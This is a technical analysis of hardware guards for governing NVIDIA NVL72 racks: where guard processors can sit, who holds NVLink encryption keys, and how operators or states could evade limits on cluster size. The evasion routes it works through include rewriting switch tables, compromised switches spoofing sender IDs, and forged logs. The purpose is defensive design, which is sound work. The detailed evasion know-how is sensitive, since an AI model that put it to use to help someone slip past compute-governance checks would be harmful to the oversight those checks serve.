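The service VM already exists for eight-accelerator servers, so running it inside a trusted execution environment seems feasible. A tenant could then check that the operator runs an unmodified Fabric Manager. But even unmodified, the Fabric Manager carries out the operator's requests, including one to add accelerator C to the tenant's partition. The attested software would also need rules for refusing some requests, such as any change to a partition while a tenant is using it.

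The operator could also try to bypass the attested program. According to NVIDIA's server guide, the switches keep their configuration when the service VM shuts down. An operator could shut down the VM, rewrite the tables with other software, and then start the attested program again. To prevent this, the switches would have to accept commands only from the attested program, or the program would have to check and rewrite every table when it starts.

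In an NVL72, Fabric Manager runs on a switch tray, so the equivalent repair would be to extend the tray's TPM measurements to Fabric Manager and the Subnet Manager. NVIDIA would also have to publish reference values for both programs and the operating system they run on. The trays already have TPMs, so this might not require new hardware.

Signed routing state would be more useful if the signature came from the switch chip instead of Fabric Manager. If the chip signed the table it was using, a tenant could check the routes without trusting Fabric Manager, which wrote them, to report them correctly. The report would also have to link each port to a particular accelerator, because port numbers alone don't identify the chips at the other end.

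A signed table describes only one moment, so an inspector would also need a record of changes, or at least a change counter that the owner can't reset. Some changes are legitimate, because NVLink SHARP has required adjustments to the switches' configuration during a customer's job since Hopper. The accelerators request these adjustments by sending special packets to Fabric Manager. The record would have to distinguish these adjustments from changes to the partitions.

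For a governed rack, signatures from the switch chip are the better fix, because the owner decides which requests to send to Fabric Manager. The signatures would give the inspector a reliable upper limit on which accelerators could communicate through the switches. Only NVIDIA could add these signatures, but Vera Rubin's switch chip already signs its measurements, and 32 of the 51 measurement entries are reserved. NVIDIA might therefore be able to add a hash of the routing table through a firmware update.

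## Where guard processors must sit

Guard processors can sit in four places in an NVL72. A guard can sit on each accelerator's NVLink path, so that all the accelerator's NVLink traffic passes through it. It can sit inside or beside each switch chip. It can replace the network cards through which data leaves the rack. Or it can stay off the data path and only hand out encryption keys.

A guard on a data path has to keep up with the traffic. For a GB200 rack, the requirements are:

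| Place | Number of guards | Traffic per guard, each way |
|---|---|---|
| On each accelerator's NVLink path | 72 | 900 GB/s |
| At each switch chip | 18 | 3,600 GB/s |
| At the network cards | 108 | 50 GB/s for the 72 cards that connect racks |
| Off the data path, holding keys | 1 to 72 | Only keys and approvals |

One Blackwell accelerator's NVLink connection carries 18 times the traffic of a 400 Gb/s network card. In the current Vera Rubin design, a guard on the NVLink path would have to handle 1.5 TB/s each way. The design's 36 switch chips would need twice as many guards as those in the GB200 rack, each handling 3 TB/s.

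### What a guard can do without the key

Suppose a guard sits on the cables between accelerator A and the switches, and A encrypts its data before it reaches the guard. With end-to-end encryption, the receiver's ID stays unencrypted because the switch needs it, so the guard can read it too. The guard can also count packets, time them and drop those for a forbidden receiver. The payload is encrypted, so the guard can't tell whether it contains gradients, model weights or a customer's text.

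With hop-by-hop encryption, the guard may observe even less, because A can also encrypt the receiver's ID. The guard then sees only the amount and timing of the traffic. The cable a packet uses doesn't reveal its receiver, since every switch chip connects to all 72 accelerators.

A guard on the path therefore has three options:

- It can be an encryption endpoint. The accelerator passes it plaintext inside a sealed enclosure, and the guard encrypts the data before it leaves.
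- It can receive a copy of the key. It then has to decrypt the traffic, or a sample of it, and confirm that the accelerator is really using that key.
- It can leave the payload alone and control only which accelerators may communicate.

The last option is enough to enforce a limit on cluster size, but not a rule about what a model computes or learns from. With hop-by-hop encryption, the guard might need the link key even to enforce the size limit, because it has to read the receiver's ID.

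### Guards on the NVLink path

*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard of this kind built for PCIe, using a reprogrammable chip placed between an accelerator and the PCIe bus. The chip reads each packet's header, including its type, sender, receiver and memory address, and looks up how to handle the packet. It blocks packets from unauthorised senders, decrypts and checks sensitive data, only checks less sensitive data for alterations, and passes harmless packets such as interrupts unchanged.

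The guard is an encryption endpoint. It agrees on a key with the customer's confidential virtual machine, which encrypts the data. The guard decrypts the data and passes plaintext to the accelerator, so the accelerator needs no encryption hardware. A sealed chassis with pressure and temperature sensors protects the connection between the guard and the accelerator.

Wang and colleagues tested this with five accelerators from three manufacturers. In their main tests, which ran the language model Llama 2 on an NVIDIA A100, the guard added 0.05–5.67% to the time for a complete response. Much of this efficiency came from batching messages and speeding up encryption on the CPU. Without these measures, responses took about nine times as long.

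The results are weak evidence about NVLink. The fastest PCIe connection in the tests carried about 32 GB/s each way, and a Blackwell accelerator's NVLink is 28 times faster. Each model also ran on a single accelerator, so the bus carried mostly commands and text once the model had loaded. An NVLink guard would have to handle heavy traffic at every layer of a model.

Such a guard wouldn't have to inspect everything in depth. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it powerful enough to check the work of one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors (processing units) they count in a Blackwell chip. The guard could then recompute a small random sample of the accelerator's work, but it would still need hardware that let the rest of the traffic through at full speed.

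The type of encryption changes how the guard fits into the rack. With end-to-end encryption, the guards at both ends share the key and the switch forwards ciphertext. With hop-by-hop encryption, the guard becomes an extra hop that decrypts data from the accelerator and re-encrypts it for the switch. NVIDIA would have to design its accelerators and switches to accept the guard as a link partner.

### Guards at the switches

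With hop-by-hop encryption, a guard inside a switch chip could read all the data that the chip decrypts. But traffic between any two accelerators spreads over 18 switch chips, so each guard would receive only about an eighteenth of it. The guards would have to combine their records to reconstruct the whole exchange.

With end-to-end encryption, a guard at the switch can read each packet's size and its sender and receiver IDs. The guard can therefore block traffic between particular accelerators and record how much data each pair exchanged. That record is better evidence of joint work than a routing table. The guard should identify accelerators by the port they connect to, since the owner's software assigns the IDs.

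*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that network cards and switches only receive information about directly connected devices, which may not be enough to determine the layout of a whole cluster. This is less of a problem inside an NVL72, where each switch chip connects directly to all 72 accelerators. It still applies to a cluster of many racks, because an NVLink switch has no information about traffic that leaves through the network cards.

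Only NVIDIA could put a guard inside the switch chip. A third party could put one beside it and have the switch send it copies of packets, but then the guard would depend on the switch to copy everything. To avoid that dependence, the guard would have to sit on all 72 of the chip's links. Petrie and Aarne would turn each switch that adds up data into a flexHEG node.

### Guards at the network cards

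NVLink encryption doesn't extend to the network cards, so the choice between hop-by-hop and end-to-end encryption doesn't affect a guard processor there. In either case, the guard can't observe any of the traffic the 72 accelerators send each other through the switches. It can read traffic that enters or leaves the rack unless the workload has encrypted it first.

The guards have to cover every way out, including the 36 BlueField-3 cards and the trays' management ports. The management ports are much slower, but a small model or a stolen key could still leave through them.

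Petrie and Aarne note that a network card can read an accelerator's memory directly. A guard in the card could use this access to check a model's state without sitting on the NVLink path. But when they wrote, NVIDIA's confidential mode blocked direct memory access by third-party devices, so NVIDIA might have to change that mode. They also warn that a sophisticated owner might fake the results of such reads over PCIe, because the data passes through several other components.

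Some researchers want to use the edge of a cluster mainly to collect evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to record raw evidence of computer use that others could use to check what the developer did. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, network taps capture enough data to identify each forward pass (one run of data through the model) and show which hardware performed it and when. Inspectors could then repeat computations on trusted machines.

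This evidence is stronger if nobody can use the rack for anything else. The system overview therefore adds physical monitoring, memory wiping and isolation from other networks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* doesn't try to detect undeclared hardware, so inspectors would need another way to find it.

### Guards that only hold keys

A guard off the data path can still decide which accelerators work together if it controls their end-to-end keys. It can also sign a record of which accelerators received those keys, which would prove which of them could have worked together over NVLink. If it controls link keys instead, it can only connect or disconnect each accelerator. In either case, it can't read the traffic unless someone sends it a copy of the ciphertext.

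In a GB200 rack, the guard could sit in the plug-in management module of each compute tray. Petrie and Aarne say the rack mostly follows an industry standard for these modules, which operators can replace without changing the motherboard. Their main objection is that the module isn't on the data path, so an attacker could more easily falsify its measurements. That objection matters less if the guard distributes keys instead of measuring traffic.

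A guard that holds the encryption keys can control an accelerator's traffic only if the accelerator can't communicate without them. The accelerator's encryption hardware must reject plaintext and any key that didn't come from the guard. If the owner's driver could load its own key, the accelerators could form a second, unapproved cluster while the guard reported only the approved one. An off-path guard therefore still needs hardware on the data path that it alone controls, and in NVIDIA's accelerators that requires NVIDIA's help.

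The table compares the four positions, assuming that the guard on the NVLink path is an encryption endpoint and that the guard at the switch directly observes the switch's traffic.

| Place and NVLink encryption | Can read | Can block | Can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink path, hop-by-hop | All its accelerator's NVLink data | Any packet at its accelerator | What its accelerator sent, but not who received it |
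| NVLink path, end-to-end | All its accelerator's NVLink data | Any packet, and reading by accelerators without the key | What its accelerator sent and who could read it |
| Switch, hop-by-hop | All data passing through the switch | Any packet in that switch | Who exchanged what through that switch |
| Switch, end-to-end | IDs, sizes and times | Traffic between chosen accelerators | Who exchanged data and how much |
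| Network cards, either kind | Unencrypted data entering or leaving the rack | Traffic in or out of the rack | How much entered and left |
| Key holder, hop-by-hop | Nothing | All of an accelerator's NVLink traffic | Which links were active |
| Key holder, end-to-end | Nothing | Reading by accelerators without the key | Who could read whose data |

### Who should hold the keys

Confidential computing and governance defend against different people. In Wang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls the host computer's operating system and can tap the PCIe bus. They trust the customer's virtual machine, which holds the keys, and let an authorised user change the guard's filtering rules. This suits a customer who wants to protect a model from the company that runs the server.

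In a governed rack, the customer might be training a forbidden model, and the operator might be helping. They may be the same company. If the customer held the keys and could change the rules, the guard would authorise whatever the customer asked for. Petrie and colleagues describe flexHEG as an "improved and extended form of confidential computing". The techniques are similar, but the keys in a governed rack must not be controlled by the customer, who is trusted with them in confidential computing.

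Petrie and Aarne divide possible attackers by whether they need to keep their cheating secret. A company evading domestic rules needs secrecy. It would probably involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them could report it, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. A state secretly breaking a treaty might use hundreds of people, and might have planted a weakness in the guards while helping to design them. A state openly breaking the treaty could assign thousands of experts to disable guards across its whole stock of accelerators.

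These attackers also have more physical access than an intruder in a cloud data centre. A tamper-evident enclosure may deter only those who need to keep their tampering secret.

End-to-end keys held by the workload would hide forbidden activity from the guards. Suppose a rule caps the total computation in a training run, and a guard at the switch has to identify training from the data passing through. If the customer's driver generated the keys, the guard would see ciphertext whether the accelerators were training a model or answering questions. It could still detect that they were communicating, but the rule doesn't forbid communication.

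A guard that holds the NVLink keys may still be unable to read the traffic, because the workload can encrypt its data in software before handing it to the NVLink hardware. To enforce rules on content, the guard would need to read the accelerator's memory or instructions, or require the workload to send data in a form it can check.

A limit on group size works even if the workload adds its own encryption. An accelerator outside the group can't remove the outer layer of encryption, so it never gets the data inside. The guards could hold the outer keys while customers kept the inner keys. This would protect customers' data from both the operator and the guards, but it would require encrypting everything twice. This is the best division of control for a limit on cluster size, because the guards don't need to read any data to enforce one.

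### Forming a cluster of eight accelerators

FlexHEG's protocol for forming encrypted clusters gives the guards this control. Suppose a rule allows groups of up to eight accelerators, and an operator wants to run a job on accelerators 1 to 8. The operator declares a directed network graph, which is a list of permitted sender-receiver pairs. If all eight exchange data with one another, the list has 56 entries, because "1 may send to 2" and "2 may send to 1" are separate permissions.

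Each guard then encrypts its session key seven times, once with each receiver's public key. It also decrypts and loads the seven session keys it receives from the other guards. It can take the public keys from a local table or request them from an outside governance system, which returns them with a signed approval and can limit the bandwidth or duration.

The local table would normally come from the manufacturer. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the guards' production publish its own table, so that others can compare the tables. A false entry could cause a guard to send its session key to an unguarded device.

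The public-key work is modest in one rack. If all 72 accelerators exchange data, the guards perform 72 × 71 = 5,112 public-key encryptions to set up the cluster. If 10,000 accelerators all communicated directly, the guards would perform about 100 million. Petrie and Aarne say a more centralised approval service could reduce this work.

The guards have to count every accelerator connected to a chip, whether directly or through other accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues describe an "adjustable cap", in which each chip checks the identity of the others and may communicate with only a certain number of them, which a regulator could change. This limits each chip's direct partners but not the size of the cluster. In a ring all-reduce, each accelerator sends to one neighbour and receives from another, so 72 accelerators could work together with only two partners each.

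An owner could also try to give guards different graphs. Suppose 16 accelerators form a ring, but each guard receives a graph with only the eight closest to its own. Every guard would find a permitted group, even though all 16 worked as one cluster. The protocol has no step for guards to confirm that they received the same graph. An outside governance system could detect the contradiction if it compared all the requests. With local tables, each guard could attach a hash of its graph to the session key, and receivers could reject keys with a different hash.

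### What encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne's 3% estimate for encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic depends on their figure of 75 operations per byte. AES-256 has 14 rounds of four operations each, or 56 in total. They round this down to 50, then add 50% for authentication. They multiply the result by 900 GB/s of traffic, counting both directions, and divide by the H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit integer operations per second.

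The same method gives 11% for the traffic between the accelerator and its memory, and 0.5% for PCIe. The memory is much faster than NVLink, so moving the guard closer to the accelerator quickly raises the cost.

The 3% figure is more useful for judging the size of dedicated circuits than for predicting how much software encryption would slow the chip. The H100 reaches 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second only when it multiplies matrices. AES consists mostly of table look-ups, shuffles and XORs, which the matrix circuits aren't designed for. Software encryption would have to run on the chip's slower general-purpose circuits and could take much more than 3% of their time.

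Blackwell's dedicated encryption circuits largely solve the speed problem for accelerators that can use them. A guard that holds the keys could leave the encryption to those circuits, but a separate guard on the NVLink path would need its own encryption circuits.

Hop-by-hop encryption also takes twice as much work across the rack as end-to-end encryption, because the switch must decrypt and re-encrypt the data. At 75 operations per byte, each Blackwell switch chip would need 5.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, four times as many as an accelerator.

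If a guard can't encrypt everything, Petrie and Aarne suggest that it authenticate only a random sample of the traffic. Every packet would appear to carry an authentication tag. Only some tags would be real, and the receiver would check only some of those, so an attacker couldn't tell which packets were safe to change.

Checking a random sample of packets could catch an unapproved device that sends a lot of data. If receivers checked one packet in 1,000, a device that sent 10,000 false packets would have less than a 0.01% chance of avoiding every check. But someone who changed a single packet would have a 99.9% chance of avoiding detection. The traffic would also be in plaintext, so the method wouldn't stop anyone from reading it. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that these gaps make the security of the whole system harder to assess.

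### Matching the position to the rule

The least demanding position depends on what the rule restricts:

| Rule | Least demanding position | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| No fast cluster larger than one rack | Network cards | Nobody can extend NVLink beyond the rack |
| No group larger than eight within a rack | Key holder with end-to-end encryption | Accelerators accept only the guards' keys |
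| Weights leave the rack only in encrypted form | Network cards | The guards can recognise weights or encrypt all outgoing data |
| A cap on a training run's total computation | NVLink path, or a guard with access to memory | The guards can read the data before the workload encrypts it |

The "fixed set" proposal, made in 2024 by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, is an example of the first rule. As O'Gara and colleagues explain, it would assemble accelerators into a pod with fast internal connections and very limited communication with the outside. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a similar restriction. It argues that governments could then relax some of the limits on who may buy chips, but warns that the restriction could also affect computing unrelated to advanced AI.

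An NVL72 would work well as a fixed set. Its NVLink cables stay inside the rack, so guards at the network cards could enforce the limit without reading any NVLink traffic. The rack would need a secure enclosure to stop the owner from rerouting those cables to another rack.

A rough calculation shows how tight the limit would have to be. Suppose two racks train copies of a model with a trillion parameters and exchange two bytes of gradients per parameter at every step. Each rack has to send 2,000 GB, or 28 GB per network card if it spreads the data evenly. At the normal 50 GB/s, this takes about half a second. If guards limited each card to 50 MB/s, the exchange would take over nine minutes, which would make this kind of training impractical.

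The limit would hardly affect a rack used to answer users' questions. The 72 cards could still send 3.6 GB per second in total, enough for 900 million four-byte tokens. Loading a 1,000 GB model would take less than five minutes.

But developers can also train with less communication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites research from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. In the example above, that would cut the exchange from nine minutes to under six seconds. The paper concludes that fixed sets may have little long-term value alone and should be combined with mechanisms that track or limit total computation.

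Guards could tighten the limit further, but a tight enough limit would interfere with ordinary work such as loading models and saving results. They could set a much lower limit on outgoing data than on incoming data, since answers to users take up little space. The owner would then need storage inside the guarded area for copies of the model saved during training.

The limit would also work only if every network card obeyed it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could secretly relay averaged gradients between clusters. With one unrestricted card in each of the two racks, the full exchange would take 40 seconds, even if the other 71 cards in each rack obeyed the limit. Sending a hundredth of the data would take less than half a second.

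Repairs are another difficulty, because replacing an accelerator changes the set. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. At the same overall rate per accelerator, 72 accelerators would have an interruption about every 26 days, though many wouldn't require a replacement. A sealed rack could include spare accelerators. Petrie and Aarne say this is easier in an NVL72 than in Google's grid of accelerators, where one failure can disrupt the routing.

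Guards at the network cards can't enforce a smaller limit inside the rack. If groups may have at most eight accelerators, guards that hold end-to-end keys can separate the groups without handling the NVLink traffic. But the owner could try other routes, such as one O'Gara and colleagues describe, which sends data over PCIe to a CPU and on to other accelerators. This would be slower than NVLink, and they suggest adding delay to PCIe to make it less useful.

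A group of eight could consist of two whole compute trays. Accelerators that share a CPU would then always be in the same group, so communication through that CPU's memory wouldn't break the rule. The remaining route between groups would be through the network cards, where guards could block or limit traffic. Key-holding guards and guards at the network cards could therefore together enforce the rule at much lower speeds than guards on the NVLink path.

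This combination probably wouldn't work on GB200 and GB300 racks, which appear to have no NVLink encryption for the guards to control. Third parties could realistically enforce only the rack-sized limit on those racks, using guards at the network cards and a sealed rack. A smaller limit would depend on the switches' partitions, which the owner's software controls. Vera Rubin racks could support key-holding guards if their NVLink encryption is end-to-end and NVIDIA lets the guards supply the keys.

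## Whether a compromised switch becomes an unguarded path

Suppose a rule limits groups to eight accelerators, and guards are meant to keep accelerators 1 to 8 separate from 9 to 16. The rule fails if a switch can connect the two groups without a guard authorising it. Petrie and Aarne's list of threats to flexHEG includes a similar attack, in which an owner secretly adds bridge devices to combine clusters that should be separate. The owner of an NVL72 wouldn't have to add anything, because every switch chip is already linked to all 72 accelerators.

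The argument that a switch can serve as an unguarded path has four premises:

1. The switch can read and write traffic on all its ports.
2. An accelerator accepts whatever arrives under the key for its link to the switch.
3. No guard can verify which accelerator really sent the data.
4. The operator controls the switch.

If all four are true, the operator can make the switch send data from accelerator 1 to accelerator 9 without any guard having approved the connection. This argument holds for hop-by-hop encryption, but not for end-to-end encryption if the guards control the keys and the accelerators refuse plaintext.

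### Testing the premises

A compromised switch can read and write everything on its ports unless the traffic is end-to-end encrypted. Even then it can send arbitrary bits through any port, but it can't attach a valid authentication tag. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing, considers an attacker who intercepts traffic at the NVLink switches or on the links. It concludes that each pair of accelerators needs its own key, but discusses this only in principle because the researchers' H100 server didn't support confidential computing across several accelerators.

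The operator may not need a switch that reads traffic, because two cooperating accelerators can communicate through any switch that forwards their packets. An uncompromised switch does this for any pair that its routing table allows. Compromising the switch becomes useful when guards check the IDs in the packets. Suppose the guard on each accelerator's NVLink path permits traffic only within that accelerator's group, and that accelerators 1 and 2 are in one group and 9 and 10 in another. Accelerator 1 sends a packet addressed to accelerator 2. A compromised switch delivers it to accelerator 9 and names accelerator 10 as the sender. Both guards record an allowed exchange, but the data has crossed from one group to the other.

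Under hop-by-hop encryption, accelerator 9 accepts the packet because the link key proves only that the packet came from the switch. Without encryption, accelerator 9 has no proof of the packet's origin. With end-to-end encryption, the tag check fails because accelerator 9 has no key for accelerator 1's messages.

Guards at the edge of the rack can't verify the sender because they can't observe NVLink traffic, whichever kind of encryption is used. A guard on an accelerator's path can't detect the false ID by itself, but several guards could detect it later by comparing records. Petrie and Aarne mention a version of this, in which guards check incoming data by comparing logs of what was in the accelerators' memory. In the example, the log at accelerator 1 would contain a packet that accelerator 2 never received. The logs would need signatures if they travelled through the switch, and they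 would have to include hashes of the data, because simple totals would miss two diverted transfers of equal size.

The guards could also verify the sender immediately by adding their own tags, using keys that the switch doesn't have. The switch could still read the data, but the guard at accelerator 9 would drop any packet without a valid tag from its own group. End-to-end authentication is therefore enough to keep the groups apart, even if the encryption is hop-by-hop. Authentication accounts for 25 of the 75 operations per byte in Petrie and Aarne's estimate, so it would take about 1% of an H100's computing capacity instead of 3%. However, the tags would no longer be valid if the switch added the data from different packets together.

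The premise that the operator controls the switch is the hardest to reject, because the operator normally runs the software that sets the routes, and the owner of a governed rack may have both physical access and a reason to cheat. Gu and colleagues make a comparable assumption about the rest of the machine, where their attacker may control the host's operating system, change an accelerator's firmware, or move accelerators between customers' virtual machines. A safer design would keep the groups apart even if the operator controlled every switch.

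End-to-end encryption achieves this only if the operator doesn't choose the keys. Otherwise, the operator could give accelerators 1 and 9 the same key and let an uncompromised switch forward traffic between them. The table shows whether the operator could join two groups without a guard detecting it.

| Position of the guards | No encryption or hop-by-hop | End-to-end, operator's keys | End-to-end, guards' keys |
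|---|---|---|---|
| Rack edge | Yes | Yes | No, if these guards also issue the NVLink keys |
| Each accelerator's NVLink path | Yes, unless the guards compare logs or add tags | Yes, unless the guards compare logs or add tags | No |

The last column assumes that nobody has compromised a guard and that the accelerators refuse plaintext.

The table matters less when the limit is the size of the whole rack. The rule already allows all 72 accelerators to work together, so a compromised switch can't connect any that should be kept apart unless somebody extends the network beyond the rack.

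### One switch chip in an NVL72

A GB200 rack has 18 switch chips, and each can carry 7.2 TB/s, counting both directions, or about 5.6% of the rack's 130 TB/s. Each accelerator can send 50 GB/s through one chip and receive as much, which matches its 400 Gb/s network card. One switch chip therefore has the same capacity as all 72 cards that connect the rack to other racks. If guards limited those cards but left one switch chip unguarded, the accelerators would still have a path of the same capacity within the rack.

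Under hop-by-hop encryption, an attacker who controls one switch chip can read only about an eighteenth of the traffic. But that chip can connect all 72 accelerators, though at a lower speed, so a limit on group size fails completely.

That speed is enough for training. Suppose the rack contains nine groups of eight accelerators, and each group trains a copy of a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a group's gradients take up 140 GB, or 17.5 GB per accelerator. To average them in a ring across the nine groups, each accelerator must send 1.78 times that amount, or 31 GB. This takes about 0.6 seconds through one switch chip, compared with 0.035 seconds through all 18. If the rest of a training step takes ten seconds, using only one chip makes the step about 6% longer, so nine permitted groups could become one forbidden training run with little loss of speed.

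Vera Rubin racks have 36 switch chips, so each carries about 2.8% of the traffic. At NVIDIA's current bandwidth figure, each chip would give each accelerator 42 GB/s each way. With more chips, less data is exposed if one is compromised, but there are more chips to protect.

If keeping the groups apart depends on the switches, every switch chip has to work correctly. Suppose each chip has a 1% chance of an undetected compromise, independent of the others. The chance that at least one is compromised is 17% with 18 chips and 30% with 36. In practice the risks wouldn't be independent, because chips with the same firmware share its flaws.

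Guards that control the link keys could cut off a suspect switch chip's links. In a GB200 rack, this would reduce NVLink bandwidth by 5.6%, provided the rack's software could run with 17 of its 18 switch chips.

### What a hostile switch can do without the keys

A hostile switch can drop or delay traffic even if it holds no keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude such attacks from what confidential computing is meant to prevent, as do Gu and colleagues. The damage can spread beyond one accelerator because an all-reduce has to wait for data from every participant. Losing NVLink can also make communication much slower. When Yin and Wang disabled it in confidential mode, NVIDIA's communication library fell back to an ordinary network protocol and reached about 10 MB/s, compared with 510 GB/s over NVLink.

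An owner who wants to evade a rule gains little by disrupting their own rack, but another country might want to sabotage it. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could plant flaws in the guard system that shut down a rival's accelerators or introduce subtle errors into their calculations. End-to-end authentication limits how much a switch could contribute to such sabotage, because altered data fails the tag check. The switch can still interrupt a calculation, but it can't change the result without detection.

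Blocked messages would be more serious if the guards also used NVLink to communicate with each other. A hostile switch could then stop a message that withdrew an accelerator's permission to join a group. Permissions should therefore expire unless the guards renew them. Petrie and Aarne's protocol already allows time limits on approvals, so blocking a renewal would end the connection.

The switch can also misdirect packets. Accelerators without the key can't read these packets, but each packet fails the tag check, and a guard might misclassify the failure as an attempt to break the rules. If the guard responded by permanently disabling the accelerator, a compromised switch could disable an honest owner's hardware. Petrie and Aarne list keeping false alarms rare among their design goals. A safer response to a failed check would be to drop the packet, record the failure and slow the connection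 if the failures continued.

Misdirected ciphertext could become readable later, because each guard in the flexHEG protocol encrypts its session key under the receiver's long-term public key. An attacker who recorded that message and the traffic, and later extracted the receiver's private key, could decrypt both. Recording everything that enters one switch chip at full load would take about 13,000 TB of storage per hour, so the attacker would have to choose what to record. The guards could prevent later decryption by agreeing on keys through a Diffie-Hellman exchange with temporary secrets and then erasing those secrets.

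Encryption also leaves the pattern of communication visible. If traffic spreads evenly over the 18 chips, each chip carries a representative 5.6% of the total, so a single chip can reveal roughly which accelerators exchange data and how much. Cooperating accelerators could also signal small amounts of information to each other through features of permitted traffic, such as its timing.

### Accelerators have to refuse plaintext

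Keeping the keys out of the switches keeps groups apart only if the accelerators block plaintext communication over NVLink. Otherwise, two accelerators without a shared key could send each other unencrypted data.

NVIDIA's accelerators accept plaintext unless the customer turns on confidential mode. According to Gu and colleagues, a memory chip attached to the accelerator can store this setting, and a change takes effect at the next reset. An owner could therefore turn the mode off and restart the accelerator. Attestation would reveal the change, but only to someone who asked for a report. In a governed rack, the guard would have to check the mode after every reset and keep the NVLink connection closed until the check succeeded.

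*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tests a system in which the accelerator releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. A governed accelerator could require the guard's approval at the same point. It would also have to keep the link closed if the key exchange failed. If it fell back to plaintext instead, a hostile switch could trigger the fallback by dropping the messages that set up the keys.

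Even confidential mode might leave a gap. For transfers between accelerators, Gu and colleagues propose using a small part of the accelerator's memory outside its protected region. The sender encrypts the data and writes it there, and the receiver copies it into protected memory and decrypts it. A customer protecting secrets has good reason to encrypt the data first, but two accelerators used to evade a limit could exchange plaintext through the same memory, and a guard that controlled only the keys wouldn't detect this. The refusal therefore has to cover everything the NVLink hardware sends and receives, including traffic to unprotected memory.

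### One key per sender

The flexHEG protocol gives every approved receiver a copy of the sender's key, so anyone who breaks into one receiver can read the sender's messages and forge new ones.

Suppose an attacker compromises accelerator 8's guard and obtains the keys of accelerators 1 to 7. A hostile switch could then send accelerator 8 copies of everything the other seven exchange. The attacker could also write a message to accelerator 2 under accelerator 1's key, and the switch could deliver it with accelerator 1's ID. The switch couldn't create the message without the key, and the compromised guard couldn't get it delivered without a switch that accepted the false ID.

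With a separate key for each pair, the attacker could forge only messages to or from accelerator 8, so fewer messages would become suspect after a break-in. But pair keys wouldn't stop a compromised guard from relaying data. An attacker who controlled one guard in each of two groups could use them to set up an unapproved connection and pass data between the groups.

In Petrie and Aarne's method for counting computation, each guard keeps a log of how many operations were performed by every accelerator whose data could have influenced its own, and sends this log ahead of any data. The receiving guard adds new entries to its own log and, for accelerators already listed, keeps the higher number. A forged message can't lower an existing entry, but it can bring in the results of an undeclared computation with a log that omits it.

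Pair keys wouldn't stop a compromised guard from sending a false log in its own name. But if it could also forge logs in the names of seven other guards, the source would be harder to find. Once inspectors discovered the break-in, they would have to question every log in the group instead of one guard's.

To reduce the risk of forgery, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each guard occasionally use its private key, which the receivers don't have, to sign a hash of the hashes of what it has already sent. A receiver could then discover any forgeries by comparing the signed record with the messages it had accepted.

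The signatures have several limits:

- They don't stop a compromised receiver from reading the sender's messages.
- They reveal a forgery only after the receiver has accepted it. With one signature per second, up to 900 GB could arrive on a Blackwell accelerator's NVLink connection before the check.
- A switch could drop the signatures themselves, so receivers would have to stop accepting data when a signature was late.
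- A lost packet could look like a forgery, because the sender's record would include data that the receiver never got.

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge the difficulty with dropped packets but don't give a solution. The sender could provide the individual hashes along with the signature. The receiver would then check that everything it had accepted was on the list and ignore entries for packets that hadn't arrived. With a 32-byte hash for every 64 kilobytes of data, the list would add only about 0.05% to the traffic. Since different receivers get different messages, the sender would need a separate list for each receiver, but one signature could cover all the lists.

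The sender could instead encrypt each message once and attach a separate tag for every receiver. A compromised receiver could then read the message but couldn't forge one that the others would accept. In a group of eight, seven 12-byte tags would add 84 bytes, about a third of the size of a 256-byte message. To reduce that overhead, the tags would have to cover larger blocks, so receivers would wait longer before they could check the data.

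### Defences and their costs

The groups can stay apart even if none of the 18 switch chips is trustworthy, provided that only the accelerators' guards hold the keys. The main drawback is the loss of in-switch reduction. Encryption seems to be a smaller drawback, judging by the bandwidth that Verma and Drean measured on Blackwell servers. This defence also needs NVIDIA's cooperation.

Where a rack needs in-switch reduction, Petrie and Aarne would make the switches flexHEG nodes. Each switch chip would need a guard and a secure enclosure, adding 18 guards to a GB200 rack or 36 to a Vera Rubin rack. The guards could share enclosures, for instance with one enclosure per switch tray.

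Giving the switches keys only for reductions would hide other messages from them, but it wouldn't isolate the groups. In the training example, the nine groups only need to exchange the sum of their gradients. A compromised switch could add the gradients from all 72 accelerators and return the total to every group, using only the reduction keys. The guard in the switch therefore has to control which accelerators' data the chip adds together. Masks that differ between groups could prevent unauthorised totals without a trusted switch, but nobody has demonstrated them at NVLink speeds.

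Attestation would have to cover the guarded switches as well as the accelerators. The abstract of a talk at CC Summit (2026) describes the challenge of attesting dozens of accelerators, CPUs and NVLink switches in a Vera Rubin NVL72 as one trusted system. This suggests NVIDIA intends to include the switches in rack attestation, though the abstract doesn't specify whether they hold NVLink keys. Checking the switches' firmware wouldn't be enough for a governed rack, because unmodified firmware still carries out the operator's routing instructions.

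The other defence is to put the whole rack in one secure enclosure, with the switches and NVLink cables inside. Petrie and Aarne expect large enclosures to be faster to develop because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. An enclosure could match the standard dimensions of the NVL72's rack, but it would have to let out about 120 kilowatts of heat without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the cooling liquid in a closed loop inside and transferring its heat to a second loop at the boundary.

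An enclosure of this size makes repairs harder, since opening it to fix a failed part could also give someone a chance to tamper with the rest. A larger surface has more places for flaws, and one successful break-in gives the attacker access to all 72 accelerators. With tray-sized enclosures, a break-in would expose only four, but the NVLink cables between trays would need encryption.

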